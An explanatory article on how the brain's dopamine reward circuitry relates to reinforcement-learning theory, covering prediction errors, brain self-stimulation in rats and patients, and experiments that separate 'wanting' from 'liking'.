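# What the brain's reward circuitry shows about how reward signals shape motivation

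## Reward, value and motivation: the terms and the brain circuit

The brain's reward circuitry is a network of regions that respond to food, drink, sex and other things an animal will work for, and that change how the animal behaves the next time. In mammals, much of this network depends on neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. James Olds and Peter Milner began its modern study in 1954, when they reported that electric current at certain sites in a rat's brain controlled the animal's behavior, perhaps more powerfully than any reward previously used in experiments.

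Computer scientists developed their own theory of learning from reward in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. A program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to take actions with good results more often. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), has one chapter on psychology and another on neuroscience because some of the field's formulas describe events in the brains of monkeys and rats surprisingly well. Reinforcement learning and neuroscience also share a vocabulary, which causes confusion because people use the word "reward" for at least four different things.

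### Four things called reward

A thirsty monkey gets a drop of apple juice when it touches a lever. The juice is a reward in the everyday sense, an object in the world. Drinking it triggers brain activity that makes the monkey more likely to touch the lever again. This activity is a reward signal, the number or neural event that a learning system uses to strengthen or weaken whatever came before it. The monkey presumably also feels pleasure from the taste. If a light always comes on before the juice, the monkey learns to expect juice when it sees the light. This expectation is an estimate of future reward.

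The reward object and the reward signal are easy to confuse because experimenters can measure the object in milliliters. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, treated reward as the positive value that a creature ascribes to an object, an act or an internal state. They noted that the same stimulus can have different values for an animal as its internal state changes. Water, for example, is worth little after a long drink. Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, describes a more exact test, in which monkeys chose between gambles and sure amounts of juice. Researchers can use these choices to plot how much each amount is worth to the animal, and the curve is often S-shaped, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. The same win of 0.15 milliliters above a gamble's average activated dopamine neurons more strongly when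 it fell on the steep part of the curve than when it fell on a flat part.

Neuroscientists distinguish "liking" from "wanting", both written in quotation marks, because experiments can change one without changing the other. "Liking" is the immediate pleasure reaction to a reward, and "wanting" is the motivational pull of a cue or object.

Reinforcement learning theory leaves out feelings and defines its terms exactly. At each moment the learner, or agent, is in some state and takes an action. The environment then moves the agent to a new state and gives it a reward, a single number. The reward function is the rule that determines how much reward a state or action produces. This rule may involve chance. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes the environment as a set of probabilities for the next state and the reward, given the current state and action.

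A designer writes a computer program's reward function and can get it wrong. In Sutton and Barto's example, a chess program rewarded for taking its opponent's pieces might learn to take them even if it loses the game as a result. Evolution has supplied the beginnings of an animal's reward function. A hungry rat does not have to learn that food is rewarding, and this unlearned kind of reward is called primary reward.

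The return is the sum of future rewards, usually with later ones counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount rate γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full if it comes at the next step and as about 0.35 if it comes ten steps after that. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts.

A policy is the rule, learned or fixed, by which an agent picks actions. A value function, written V(s), is a learned estimate of the return to expect from state s if the agent keeps following its policy. The reward and value of the same state can differ. Sutton and Barto show this with a small grid where an agent moves at random and loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge. One square pays 10 points and then moves the agent to the bottom edge, where bumps are likely. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the value of that square is 8.8, less than the 10 it pays. Another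 square pays 5 and moves the agent somewhere better, and its value is 5.3. Values depend on rewards, since without rewards there would be nothing to estimate, but a sensible agent chooses by value because a large reward now may lead somewhere bad.

### The prediction error, step by step

To learn a value function, an agent could wait until every reward in an episode has arrived, add them up, and correct its estimates at the end. That requires a good memory for everything it did on the way. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Barto brought into psychology in the 1980s, makes a correction at every step by comparing two successive estimates:

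δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has reached, and r is the reward it received on the way. The result, δ (delta), is the reward prediction error: the reward that arrived, plus the new expectations, minus the old ones. The agent then moves its old estimate toward the new one by a fraction α, the learning rate:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Suppose that a light comes on, a reward of 1 follows, and the trial ends. Let α be 0.5 and, for simplicity, let γ be 1. On the first trial the light has no value yet, so the error at the reward is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the light rises to 0.5. On the second trial the agent half expects the reward, so the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the value rises to 0.75. On the third trial the error is 0.25 and the value reaches 0.875. The error halves on every trial as the value approaches 1.

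Meanwhile, a second error grows at the start of the trial. The light comes on without warning, so the animal expects nothing just before it. The light's appearance therefore produces an error equal to the light's value, which is zero on the first trial, 0.5 on the second and 0.75 on the third. The moment before the light should gain some value too, but in an animal's life such moments mostly lead to nothing, so their value stays low. Over training, the error moves from the reward to the light. If the experimenter withholds the reward on the fourth trial, the error at the time of the missing reward is 0 + 0 − 0.875, and the value of the light falls by half.

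| Trial | Light's value before | Error when the light appears | Error when the reward is due | Light's value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 (no reward) | 0.875 | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

If a tone now sounds before the light, whose value is 0.875, the step from tone to light produces an error of 0 + 0.875 − 0, even though no reward falls between them. The value of the tone rises to about 0.44. The agent has learned from its own prediction, as animals also do in what psychologists call second-order conditioning. The formula also accounts for blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and the experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound, because the light already predicts the food and there is no error left to learn from.

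The reward signal is therefore one term in the prediction error, the sum that changes the estimates. Any signal that changes what a system learns is a teaching signal, so the prediction error is a teaching signal even when no reward is present.

Schultz reasons that a fully predicted reward produces no error, so only a better reward will produce one, and that better reward raises the prediction again. He proposes that this cycle pulls animals toward the best rewards available, which helps them survive and may also cause "restlessness and greed". He bases the proposal on separate findings about dopamine and behavior, and no single finding establishes it.

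### Where a learner keeps what it pursues

The formula trains estimates but doesn't specify which part of the learner picks the action, and this varies between designs. Sutton and Barto compare the designs using an imaginary rat in a maze, where it must choose left or right at two forks in a row. If the rat goes left at the first fork, it can then go left to an empty box or right to a box worth 4. If it goes right at the first fork, it can reach boxes worth 2 and 3.

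One kind of rat stores a number for each turn at each fork. After enough runs the numbers are right (4 for the first left turn, 3 for the first right turn, and so on), and the rat takes whichever turn has the larger number. It chooses using only these numbers and has no record of what the boxes hold or which fork leads where. Such methods are called model-free because they use no model of the environment.

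The actor-critic method is also model-free but has two parts. The critic learns a value function by the temporal-difference rule, and the actor holds the policy. Both receive the same prediction error. The critic uses it to adjust its estimates so that the next error will be smaller. The actor makes an action more likely if a positive error followed it and less likely if a negative error did. In the version that Sutton and Barto describe, the actor has no direct access to the reward signal. The reward is used in the critic's calculation but not stored. The actor keeps tendencies to take particular actions in particular states, and the critic keeps estimates of the states' values. Some policy-gradient methods have no critic and make sampled actions more or less likely in proportion to the reward that followed.

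A third rat plans. It has learned a model of the maze, consisting of a map of where each turn leads and a list of what each box is worth. At the first fork it mentally runs through the possible routes and takes the one to the box worth most on its list. If someone puts this rat straight into the box worth 4 and it finds that the box is now worth only 1, it changes that one entry, and on its next run it goes right twice and collects 3. The rat with stored turns would keep turning left and then right until it had made the trip, possibly many times, and corrected its numbers one by one.

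Real rats do both. Sutton and Barto describe an experiment, published by Adams and Dickinson in 1981, in which rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then removed the lever, let the rats eat pellets freely, and gave some of them injections that made them sick. By the third such session, none of the injected rats would eat a pellet. The next day the experimenters put back the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, and the injected rats pressed it much less than the others from the start. They had never been sick after pressing the lever, so they must have combined what they knew about the lever bringing pellets with what they had learned about pellets being bad. Some psychologists disagree, but the widely accepted explanation is that the rats planned with a model.

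In a follow-up in 1982, Adams trained some rats for 100 rewarded presses and others for 500, using the same lever and pellets. Making the pellets repulsive sharply reduced pressing in the rats with less training. It had little effect on the rats with more, and if anything they pressed harder. The rats pressed to get pellets after 100 presses, but after 500 they pressed whether or not they wanted them. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan suggested in 2005 that the brain runs a planning process and a model-free process side by side and acts on whichever is more reliable. Planning needs little experience to become useful, so it would lead at first. The model-free process relies on cached values, which need a lot of experience but avoid the planner's mistakes, so it would take over later. Other researchers have proposed different ways for the brain to choose between the two, and the question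 is still open.

### The circuit

The cell bodies of most dopamine neurons lie in two clusters in the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra pars compacta. These neurons are few relative to the area they reach, but the output fiber of each one branches so widely that it makes roughly 500,000 contacts with other cells. This makes it well suited to sending the same signal to many places. The densest connections go to the striatum, a structure at the base of the forebrain that receives input from almost the whole cerebral cortex. The cortex supplies information about what the animal sees and hears, its movements and the state of its body. Output from the striatum loops back to the frontal and motor cortex, so activity in the striatum can influence what the animal does.

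These pathways meet on the tiny spines of the striatum's main cells. Fibers from the cortex make contact at the tip of a spine, and dopamine fibers make contact at its stem. Evidence is growing that the connections from cortex to striatum become lastingly stronger or weaker only when dopamine arrives at the right moment, which is the effect a teaching signal would need to have.

Anatomists divide the striatum into an upper part, the dorsal striatum, which is more involved in selecting actions, and a lower part, the ventral striatum, which is more involved in the value of things. In 2008, Yuji Takahashi, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and Yael Niv proposed that the dorsal striatum works as an actor and the ventral striatum as the value-learning part of a critic, with dopamine neurons delivering the same prediction error to both. Sutton and Barto think this idea fits the anatomy well but needs refinement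 before it can count as a full model. Planning doesn't map as neatly onto one region in this scheme, although the frontal cortex, which also receives dopamine, contributes to it.

Dopamine neurons can receive information about primary reward from the hypothalamus and the brainstem. The hypothalamus, a small region above the brainstem, monitors hunger, thirst, body temperature and hormones. The brainstem receives taste signals from the tongue and other signals from the gut. Both connect to the dopamine neurons, directly and through other regions, and can signal that the animal has eaten and that it needed food. Many other regions contribute as well. Sutton and Barto consider it unlikely that the brain contains a single master reward signal like the *r* in the formula. They regard *r* as the net effect of many signals on the dopamine neurons, so we should not expect to find it by recording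 from any one cell.

The 1997 article by Schultz and colleagues tied this circuit to the formula by comparing the temporal-difference model with recordings that Schultz's laboratory had made from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey learned to touch a lever when a small light came on to get a drop of juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. Several days later, they no longer responded to the juice and instead fired when the light came on. When the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, their firing dropped below its resting rate exactly when the juice was due, more than a second after the light, although no cue in between marked the time. The formula gives the same pattern of errors: positive for a surprising reward, zero for an expected one, negative for a missing one and, after training, positive at the light. Each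 kind of response appeared in 55 to 80 percent of the neurons. The bursts did not differ between juice and a morsel of apple, and a puff of air to the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth did not produce them.

Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski had published the hypothesis behind the article a year earlier. Montague told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that it had been rejected seven times first. The hypothesis is appealing partly because nobody designed its formula, temporal-difference learning, to fit dopamine. The formula came from work on computation and animal behavior, many years before recordings revealed the match.

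Recordings alone show only that dopamine firing goes along with prediction errors. In a 2013 rat experiment, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the firing causes learning. They used light to trigger bursts in dopamine neurons when an expected reward failed to come and the neurons would normally have paused. The rats kept responding when they would ordinarily have slowed down. With the same technique, rats also learned about a cue that blocking would otherwise have kept them from learning about. So a dopamine burst at the right moment can cause learning in a mammal. In fruit flies, bursts in at least one group of dopamine neurons act like an electric shock and cause the flies to learn avoidance, which suggests that what an animal learns depends on how the neurons are connected, not on dopamine itself.

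The 1997 account has limits, some of which Schultz and colleagues acknowledged. It describes the dopamine signal as a single number measuring how much better things went than expected, which doesn't identify the reward. An animal that learned only from this number might approach food when it was thirsty, so other parts of the brain must keep track of which reward is which. Some dopamine signals don't fit the account, but its core has held up well, and most neuroscientists who study learning from reward accept it. If the account is right, dopamine is not simply the brain's reward signal, as was once thought, because dopamine neurons hardly react to a fully expected drop of juice even though the juice is still a reward.

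### From the signal to the motive

In textbook definitions, the reward signal both changes the learner and defines its goal. For Sutton and Barto, an agent's only aim is to collect as much reward as it can over time. This is true by definition in a formal problem, but whether it holds for an actual rat or trained program is an empirical question.

The philosopher de Font-Reaulx calls this the puzzle of reward in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), a talk given at the University of Massachusetts. Whatever plays the teaching role in humans should be simple enough to be an innate signal, like those that sugar or injury sets off. Whatever plays the role of goal should be something people actually try to achieve, such as proving theorems or bringing up happy children. If the goal is the innate signal, then science and love are only roundabout ways of getting it. If the goals are acquired, it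 is hard to say what taught them. De Font-Reaulx separates the two roles. He argues that reward signals are evidence about what is worth having, much as the pattern of light on the retina is evidence about how far away a thing is without itself being a distance. His argument is about how to model minds and does not rest on new experiments.

We can ask the same question, without taking a side, about a rat with an electrode in its brain, a young songbird or a language model in training: given the reward signal, what does the learner come to pursue? Watching the training seldom answers this, because the signal, its trigger and the behavior occur together, so a learner pursuing any one of them looks much the same as a learner pursuing another. Answering it requires separating them, as Adams and Dickinson did by making the pellets unappealing to rats while leaving the lever unchanged.

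## Rats and patients who could stimulate their own brains

An electrode in the brain can produce a reward signal without any of the things that normally cause one. Acting on the signal directly in this way is called wireheading, and Olds and Milner discovered by accident that rats will do it. A rat that presses a lever for electric current gets no food, drink or mate, so an experimenter can at least rule those out as its goal.

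### The misplaced electrode

Olds was a psychologist with little knowledge of the brain when he went to work under Donald Hebb at McGill University in Montreal. Milner, who was still a graduate student, taught him how to implant electrodes. They meant to stimulate a part of the midbrain that helps control sleep. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, recounts that Olds put the electrode much too far forward in his first rat. An X-ray revealed the mistake, but the rat died before the tests were over and nobody could recover its brain. The electrode was probably in or near the septal area, a region in the middle of the forebrain.

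In his essay *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, Olds describes giving the rat half a second of current whenever it walked into one corner of its enclosure. The rat left and came back after the first stimulation, came back sooner after the second, and stayed after the third. Olds could then steer it to any corner by stimulating it after each step in the right direction. HedWeb's *James Olds* reprints part of a 1956 *Scientific American* article in which Olds describes a harder test. He starved the rat for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with food at the end of both arms, but stimulated it halfway along the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point and stop, and it never went on to the food.

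Olds and Milner then let rats deliver the current themselves by pressing a lever. The first rat learned to do this within about five minutes and pressed roughly every five seconds. When the experimenter turned off the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

Olds and Milner published results for 15 rats, most of which had electrodes in different places, in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954). They divided each session into 30-second intervals and counted the intervals in which the rat responded, first with the current on and then with it off. The figures below are from SimpleStudy's study guide, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*.

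| Electrode site | Rats | Time responding, current on | Time responding, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Corpus callosum | 1 | 6% | 3% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The two rats in the bottom row pressed only when pressing did nothing, which suggests that the current was unpleasant to them. Most sites were tested in only one or two rats, so the experiment could show that location mattered but could not map the brain.

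In a larger study, *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) reported on 76 electrodes scattered through the midbrain and forebrain. Rats worked for the current at 36 of these points, avoided it at 11 and showed no preference at the other 29. An unrewarded rat pressed the pedal about 25 times in its first hour and five times an hour or less after that. It pressed more at first because the pedal lay under the only opening it could look out of. Rats with electrodes near the front of the forebrain pressed about 200 times an hour. The rate was often around 5,000 an hour in the back of the hypothalamus and reached 7,000 at one midbrain site.

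The rats would also endure pain and hunger for the stimulation. Olds made them cross an electrified grid to reach the next pedal, and well-fed rats tolerated stronger shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had gone a day without food tolerated for a meal. When hungry rats had to choose between food and stimulation during the only 45 minutes a day in which they could eat, they almost stopped eating, and he had to intervene to keep them from starving. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Rats didn't press this persistently for stimulation everywhere in the brain. A rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed about 1,000 times in a one-hour session and about the same number when it had the pedal for a full day, apparently because it had had enough.

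### From reinforcement to pleasure

Most psychologists in the early 1950s thought that animals act to reduce discomfort, and that eating, for example, is rewarding because it ends hunger. Olds thought his rats refuted this because they worked to add excitation to their brains. His colleagues suggested that the current might have agitated the rat, so that in a small box with a big lever it was bound to hit the lever. They also suggested that each stimulation might have left something like an itch, which the rat relieved with another stimulation.

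The maze results were evidence against both explanations. Rats made fewer wrong turns from trial to trial, which agitation alone would not explain. Their first run each morning was also faster than the first run of the previous day, when any itch from the day before should have been gone. That run took over 100 seconds on the first day and about 12 on the fourth, before the rats had received any current that day.

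These tests are good evidence that the rats pursued the stimulation, but they can't show whether the rats enjoyed it. According to Norgren, who studied under Olds, psychologists at the time used "reinforcement" and "reward" as synonyms, and "reward" meant pleasure. Showing that the current reinforced behavior was therefore enough for them to call its targets pleasure centers, a phrase Olds used in the title of his 1956 article. Olds also thought his first rat looked happy, though he joked about how he could know. Other laboratories have confirmed the brain sites many times, but the idea that they produce pleasure was a hypothesis.

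### Three patients

Patients, unlike rats, can say what stimulation feels like. From the 1950s on, Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, put electrodes in the brains of psychiatric and neurological patients. In 1972 he and Charles Moan described a 24-year-old man with epilepsy and depression. They had stimulated his septal area as part of an attempt to make him heterosexual, an aim few doctors would defend now. When they gave him a button to stimulate himself, he pressed it as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when they took it away. He reported pleasure, warmth, alertness and strong sexual arousal. Heath took this as proof of a pleasure site. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, later doubted that interpretation because the current had mainly made the man want sex and want to press again, and had not by itself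 brought him to orgasm.

Russell Portenoy and colleagues reported a case with a worse outcome in 1986. Doctors had implanted an electrode in the thalamus of a middle-aged woman with unbearable chronic pain and given her a device to turn on and adjust the current. According to Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an excerpt from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, she found the stimulation erotic, and especially good when she turned it up almost to full strength and pressed repeatedly. Over the next two years she spent whole days using the device, neglected her husband, her children and her hygiene, and continued even though the stimulation disturbed her heart rhythm several times. She developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. Portenoy and colleagues also reported that she sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the device, then demanded it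 back, and that she developed anxiety attacks.

Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins published the third case in 2012. Their patient was a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, had already eased his symptoms. When his stimulator needed a new battery, Synofzik, a neurologist, tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10.

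At 1 volt the man rated his well-being at 2 and his anxiety at 8, and at 2 volts he rated them at 3 and 6. At 4 volts he rated his well-being at 10, reported no anxiety, and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts he felt ecstatic and close to losing control, his anxiety rose to 7, and he called it "fantastic but a bit too much." He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, which left him close to normal on both scales.

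The next day, before going home, he asked Synofzik to turn up the stimulation after all. He said he felt fine but wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, saying that constant rapture might be unhealthy and that people need room for their moods to rise and fall. The man gave in, went home at 3 volts and agreed to come for checkups. He eventually stopped coming, and his doctors lost track of him. Synofzik and his coauthors argued that doctors need not raise stimulation above a therapeutic level just because a patient asks. They saw nothing wrong in principle with using stimulation to make people happier, but objected that it was risky and expensive and that nobody had shown it would benefit them.

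### Mice that switch on their own dopamine neurons

An electric current excites every kind of cell and fiber near the electrode's tip, so we can't tell from these cases which cells mattered. Drug studies later convinced most researchers that dopamine neurons play a crucial part. Optogenetics, the light technique that Steinberg and colleagues used in rats, lets researchers activate those neurons alone.

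In 2015, Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and colleagues at the University of Geneva let mice press a lever to activate their own dopamine neurons. All of the mice learned to do it. The researchers then paired the stimulation with a mild electric shock to the feet. Some mice stopped pressing and others continued. In a 2018 follow-up, about 60 percent continued despite the shocks.

The two groups differed partly in the connections from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, to the dorsal striatum. These connections had become lastingly stronger in the mice that persisted. When the researchers strengthened them in mice that had stopped, those mice began to press compulsively, and weakening them in persistent mice had the opposite effect. So the stimulation was enough to make any mouse press, but compulsion depended on a further change that occurred in only some of them.

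The prediction error formula suggests why stimulation can be so motivating. An animal learns less from a food reward as it comes to expect it, but if light or current triggers the dopamine burst directly, expecting the burst does not cancel it. With the same learning rate as in the earlier example, the error is 1 every time, and the value of the lever goes from 0.5 to 1 to 1.5 and keeps rising instead of leveling off near 1. David Redish based a model of drug addiction on this idea in 2004. Real animals do level off, so the formula can't be the whole explanation.

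It also leaves open whether the animal wants the stimulation or has only acquired a strong tendency to press. Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, found that this depends on how fast the neurons fire. At 20 pulses a second, which is close to a natural prediction error, rats pressed if every press delivered a burst but did not keep pressing when each burst took more presses. At 50 pulses a second they worked hard and behaved as if they expected a particular reward. The rats could therefore learn from a dopamine signal of ordinary strength without it becoming a goal they would work hard for.

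### Pleasure or urge

The German patient's case is the best evidence that stimulation gives pleasure. He rated his happiness at each setting, his ratings rose with the voltage, and the next day he asked for more happiness. There is little reason to doubt that he felt pleasure. The woman with the thalamic electrode also described pleasure, at least at first. But if she kept pressing only for pleasure, it is hard to see why she would beg her family to take the device away. Her behavior looks more like that of someone with an urge she no longer endorsed.

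There are signs of an urge in the rats too. After its first stimulation, a rat in Olds's box sniffed in every corner and handled whatever was in its path until it hit the pedal again. This searching is an odd response to a satisfying experience. According to a later review, *Seeking motivation and reward*, the manipulations that animals will work for generally make them run about, sniff, and work harder for other rewards. Olds also noticed that the electrodes that made rats eat more were usually the ones for which they pressed the pedal fastest. If the current felt like a good meal, we would expect it to reduce their appetite.

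An urge can even occur without any pleasure that the person notices. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe a study in which cocaine users chose between a button that gave a very low dose and one that gave salt water. The users said that both buttons were worthless and insisted that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Robinson and Berridge argue that dopamine produces "wanting" and not "liking", a claim that rests mainly on experiments on rats' reactions to tastes.

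On this evidence, neither interpretation explains every case. The electrodes were in different places, each affected a mixture of cells, and three patients are too few to separate the effects. But how often a person or animal presses is a poor measure of how much they enjoy the stimulation, so Olds's rat experiments did not justify the name "pleasure center."

### Contact came first

In all of these cases, the animal or patient received the stimulation before starting to pursue it. Olds gave his first rat its first jolts, and later rats stepped on the pedal by chance. The woman in pain was using her device for its intended purpose when she discovered what else it could do. The German patient asked for a higher setting a day after he had felt 4 volts. None of the rats or mice went looking for the signal they had been learning from all their lives, and it is hard to see how they could have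 known it existed.

Stimulating the reward system also doesn't always make an animal or person seek more of it. The Geneva mice are the only group here with a known rate of compulsion, and that rate applies to one kind of stimulation and one level of punishment. Published case reports can't give a rate for people, because doctors write up the patients who surprise them. Schlaepfer, who has stimulated another part of the reward system in people with depression, told Frank that he had never seen it make a patient manic. When he set the current too high, the worst reaction was a tingling, as if from too much coffee.

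Unlike rats, people can be told what to expect. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who treats depression by stimulating a different region, told Frank about a patient with a past alcohol problem who went home after her operation and waited for the electrodes to make her feel drunk or euphoric. She knew that feeling from drinking, but the stimulation never produced it, and Mayberg had to explain that there was nothing to wait for.

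## Rats that want what they have never liked

Lever pressing is a poor guide to enjoyment, so experimenters who want to measure pleasure need a sign of it that appears even when the animal has made no effort. Rats show such a sign when they taste food.

### Pleasure on a rat's face

Babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats do much the same. In the taste reactivity test, an experimenter squirts a solution into a rat's mouth through an implanted tube, films the rat's face and counts its reactions in slow-motion playback. Sideways movements of the tongue and licking of the paws count as "liking", and gapes and shakes of the head count as disgust. The rat doesn't have to approach the solution or choose to drink it, so the test works as well on a rat that has lost all interest in food as on a hungry one.

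The reactions depend on more than the chemistry of the taste. A rat that has learned to associate sugar with sickness gapes at it. When a rat is short of sodium, it shows "liking" reactions to salt water that it would normally find too strong to drink. These reactions don't prove that the rat feels pleasure, though. Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren reported in 1978 that rats still make them after surgeons have disconnected the forebrain from the brainstem.

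### Rats without dopamine and mice with too much

In the 1980s Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson believed, as most researchers did, that dopamine produces the pleasure of a reward. In their 30-year review of their theory of addiction, they recall expecting drugs that block dopamine receptors to reduce rats' "liking" reactions to sugar, but the drugs made no difference. Berridge and his collaborators also used a toxin to destroy 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in rats' nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum. These rats never ate or drank on their own or pursued any other reward, but they reacted to sugar in the mouth just as normal rats do.

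The rats' reactions could also still change after the toxin. When the experimenters taught them to associate a sweet taste with sickness, they began to gape at it. A drug that makes food taste better without acting on dopamine increased their "liking" reactions to a different sweet taste.

Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, concluded that dopamine produces neither pleasure nor learning about rewards, and that it may instead produce incentive salience, their name for "wanting". The conclusion about learning goes further than the evidence. Rats that learn to dislike a taste without dopamine show only that some learning doesn't need it, and Steinberg's experiment with light-triggered dopamine bursts is good evidence that dopamine can cause learning.

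Raising dopamine should then increase effort without increasing "liking." Susana Peciña, Berridge and colleagues tested this in 2003 with mutant mice that had a tenth of the usual amount of the protein that clears dopamine from between cells, and so had about 70 percent more dopamine there. The mice ate and drank more than ordinary mice. In a runway leading to a sweet reward, they left the start box sooner, stopped less often on the way and needed fewer trials to learn the task. But they made no more "liking" reactions to sucrose than ordinary mice did.

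In studies of people, too, suppressing dopamine lowers their ratings of how much they want a reward, including a drug, but not of how much they like it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give milkshakes normal ratings even when they are apathetic about getting one.

Some theorists have proposed that dopamine adjusts how much energy an animal puts into everything it does, which would be a simpler explanation for some of these results. The rats without dopamine would have been too sluggish to eat, and the mutant mice would merely have been livelier. But more energy would not make a rat run to one object and ignore a similar one nearby, and a later experiment tested for that selective attraction.

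### The salt lever

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, asked whether a cue that had only predicted something disgusting could suddenly become attractive. They trained 12 rats with three metal levers. When the salt lever slid out of the wall and a sound played, a solution three times as salty as seawater squirted into the rat's mouth. A lever in the opposite wall and a different sound predicted a squirt of sugar solution. A third lever predicted nothing. The rats got the squirts whatever they did, so touching a lever gained them nothing.

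After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever whenever it appeared. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

The researchers then injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together mimic the effects of a severe sodium shortage. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so none of these rats had ever been in that state. The next day the levers appeared without any squirts, so the rats could not discover that salt now tasted good.

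The rats approached the salt lever the first time it came out. Within seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it, and they pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and hardly approached the control lever, so a general rise in energy would not explain the change. The sugar lever may have helped by teaching the rats that a lever can be worth approaching, but they did not apply that lesson to the control lever.

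The researchers let the rats taste the salt again only after this test. The rats made about 40 times as many "liking" reactions to it as on any earlier day, and fewer than half as many disgust reactions. Tasting the salt did not make the lever more attractive, so the whole change in the lever's appeal had come before the taste. Five days later, when the rats' sodium had returned to normal, they partly went back to avoiding the lever, although they had not tasted the strong salt solution since the day of the test.

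Temporal-difference learning does not predict this. Suppose the salt is worth −1. After 50 pairings the lever's value is close to −1, and it stays there until the rat gets something better or worse than expected. Samuel McClure, Nathaniel Daw and Read Montague had proposed that the "wanting" a cue triggers is this learned value. If they were right, the rats should have kept away from the lever until they had tasted the salt and found it better than expected.

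The result separates "wanting" from learned value, but not from "liking". More than 80 percent of the rats made "liking" reactions to the salt lever itself before they had tasted the salt, and they also "liked" the salt when it came, though they never had before.

To see which brain regions were involved, the researchers measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after intense activity, in 21 other rats. Together, the salt lever and the sodium shortage increased Fos by about 1,700 percent in one part of the nucleus accumbens and by more than 450 percent in the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons lie. The shortage alone produced smaller increases in fewer regions. The percentages are rough because the 21 rats were split among four conditions, and Fos shows that cells were active but not whether they released dopamine.

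Other evidence makes the role of dopamine less certain. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that a drug that blocks dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on animals' appetite for salt, though it did affect how much water they drank. This is compatible with the lever results, because an appetite for salt is not the same as attraction to a lever that predicts salt. But it suggests that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens isn't necessary for every kind of "wanting".

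### Bodily state in the formula

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009), published four years before the lever experiment, presented a formula that allows for such a reversal. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea behind the formula to two psychologists. In the 1970s, Dalbir Bindra proposed that a cue takes on some of the motivational pull of its reward. In the 1980s, Frederick Toates added that the strength of this pull depends on the animal's bodily state.

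The model keeps the learned values of temporal-difference learning and adds a factor κ (kappa) for the animal's present state. When the animal meets the cue, its brain combines the stored reward *r* with κ, and then adds the discounted value of whatever comes next. Zhang and colleagues give two ways to combine them:

"wanting" = κr + γV(s′), or

"wanting" = r + log κ + γV(s′)

If the rat's state is the same as it was in training, κ is 1 and both versions give the ordinary learned value. An appetite raises κ above 1 and satiety lowers it below 1. The stored value doesn't change, so the rat doesn't have to unlearn anything when its appetite passes.

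Now take a lever with a learned salt value of −1 and nothing of value after it. With natural logarithms, the two versions give these results:

| κ | Multiplying: −1 × κ | Adding: −1 + log κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.2 | −2.61 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 | −0.31 |
| 5 | −5 | 0.61 |

If the brain multiplied the lever's value of −1 by a positive κ, the result would always be negative, and a stronger appetite for salt would make the lever more repulsive. Adding log κ instead raises the value, which becomes positive once κ passes about 2.7.

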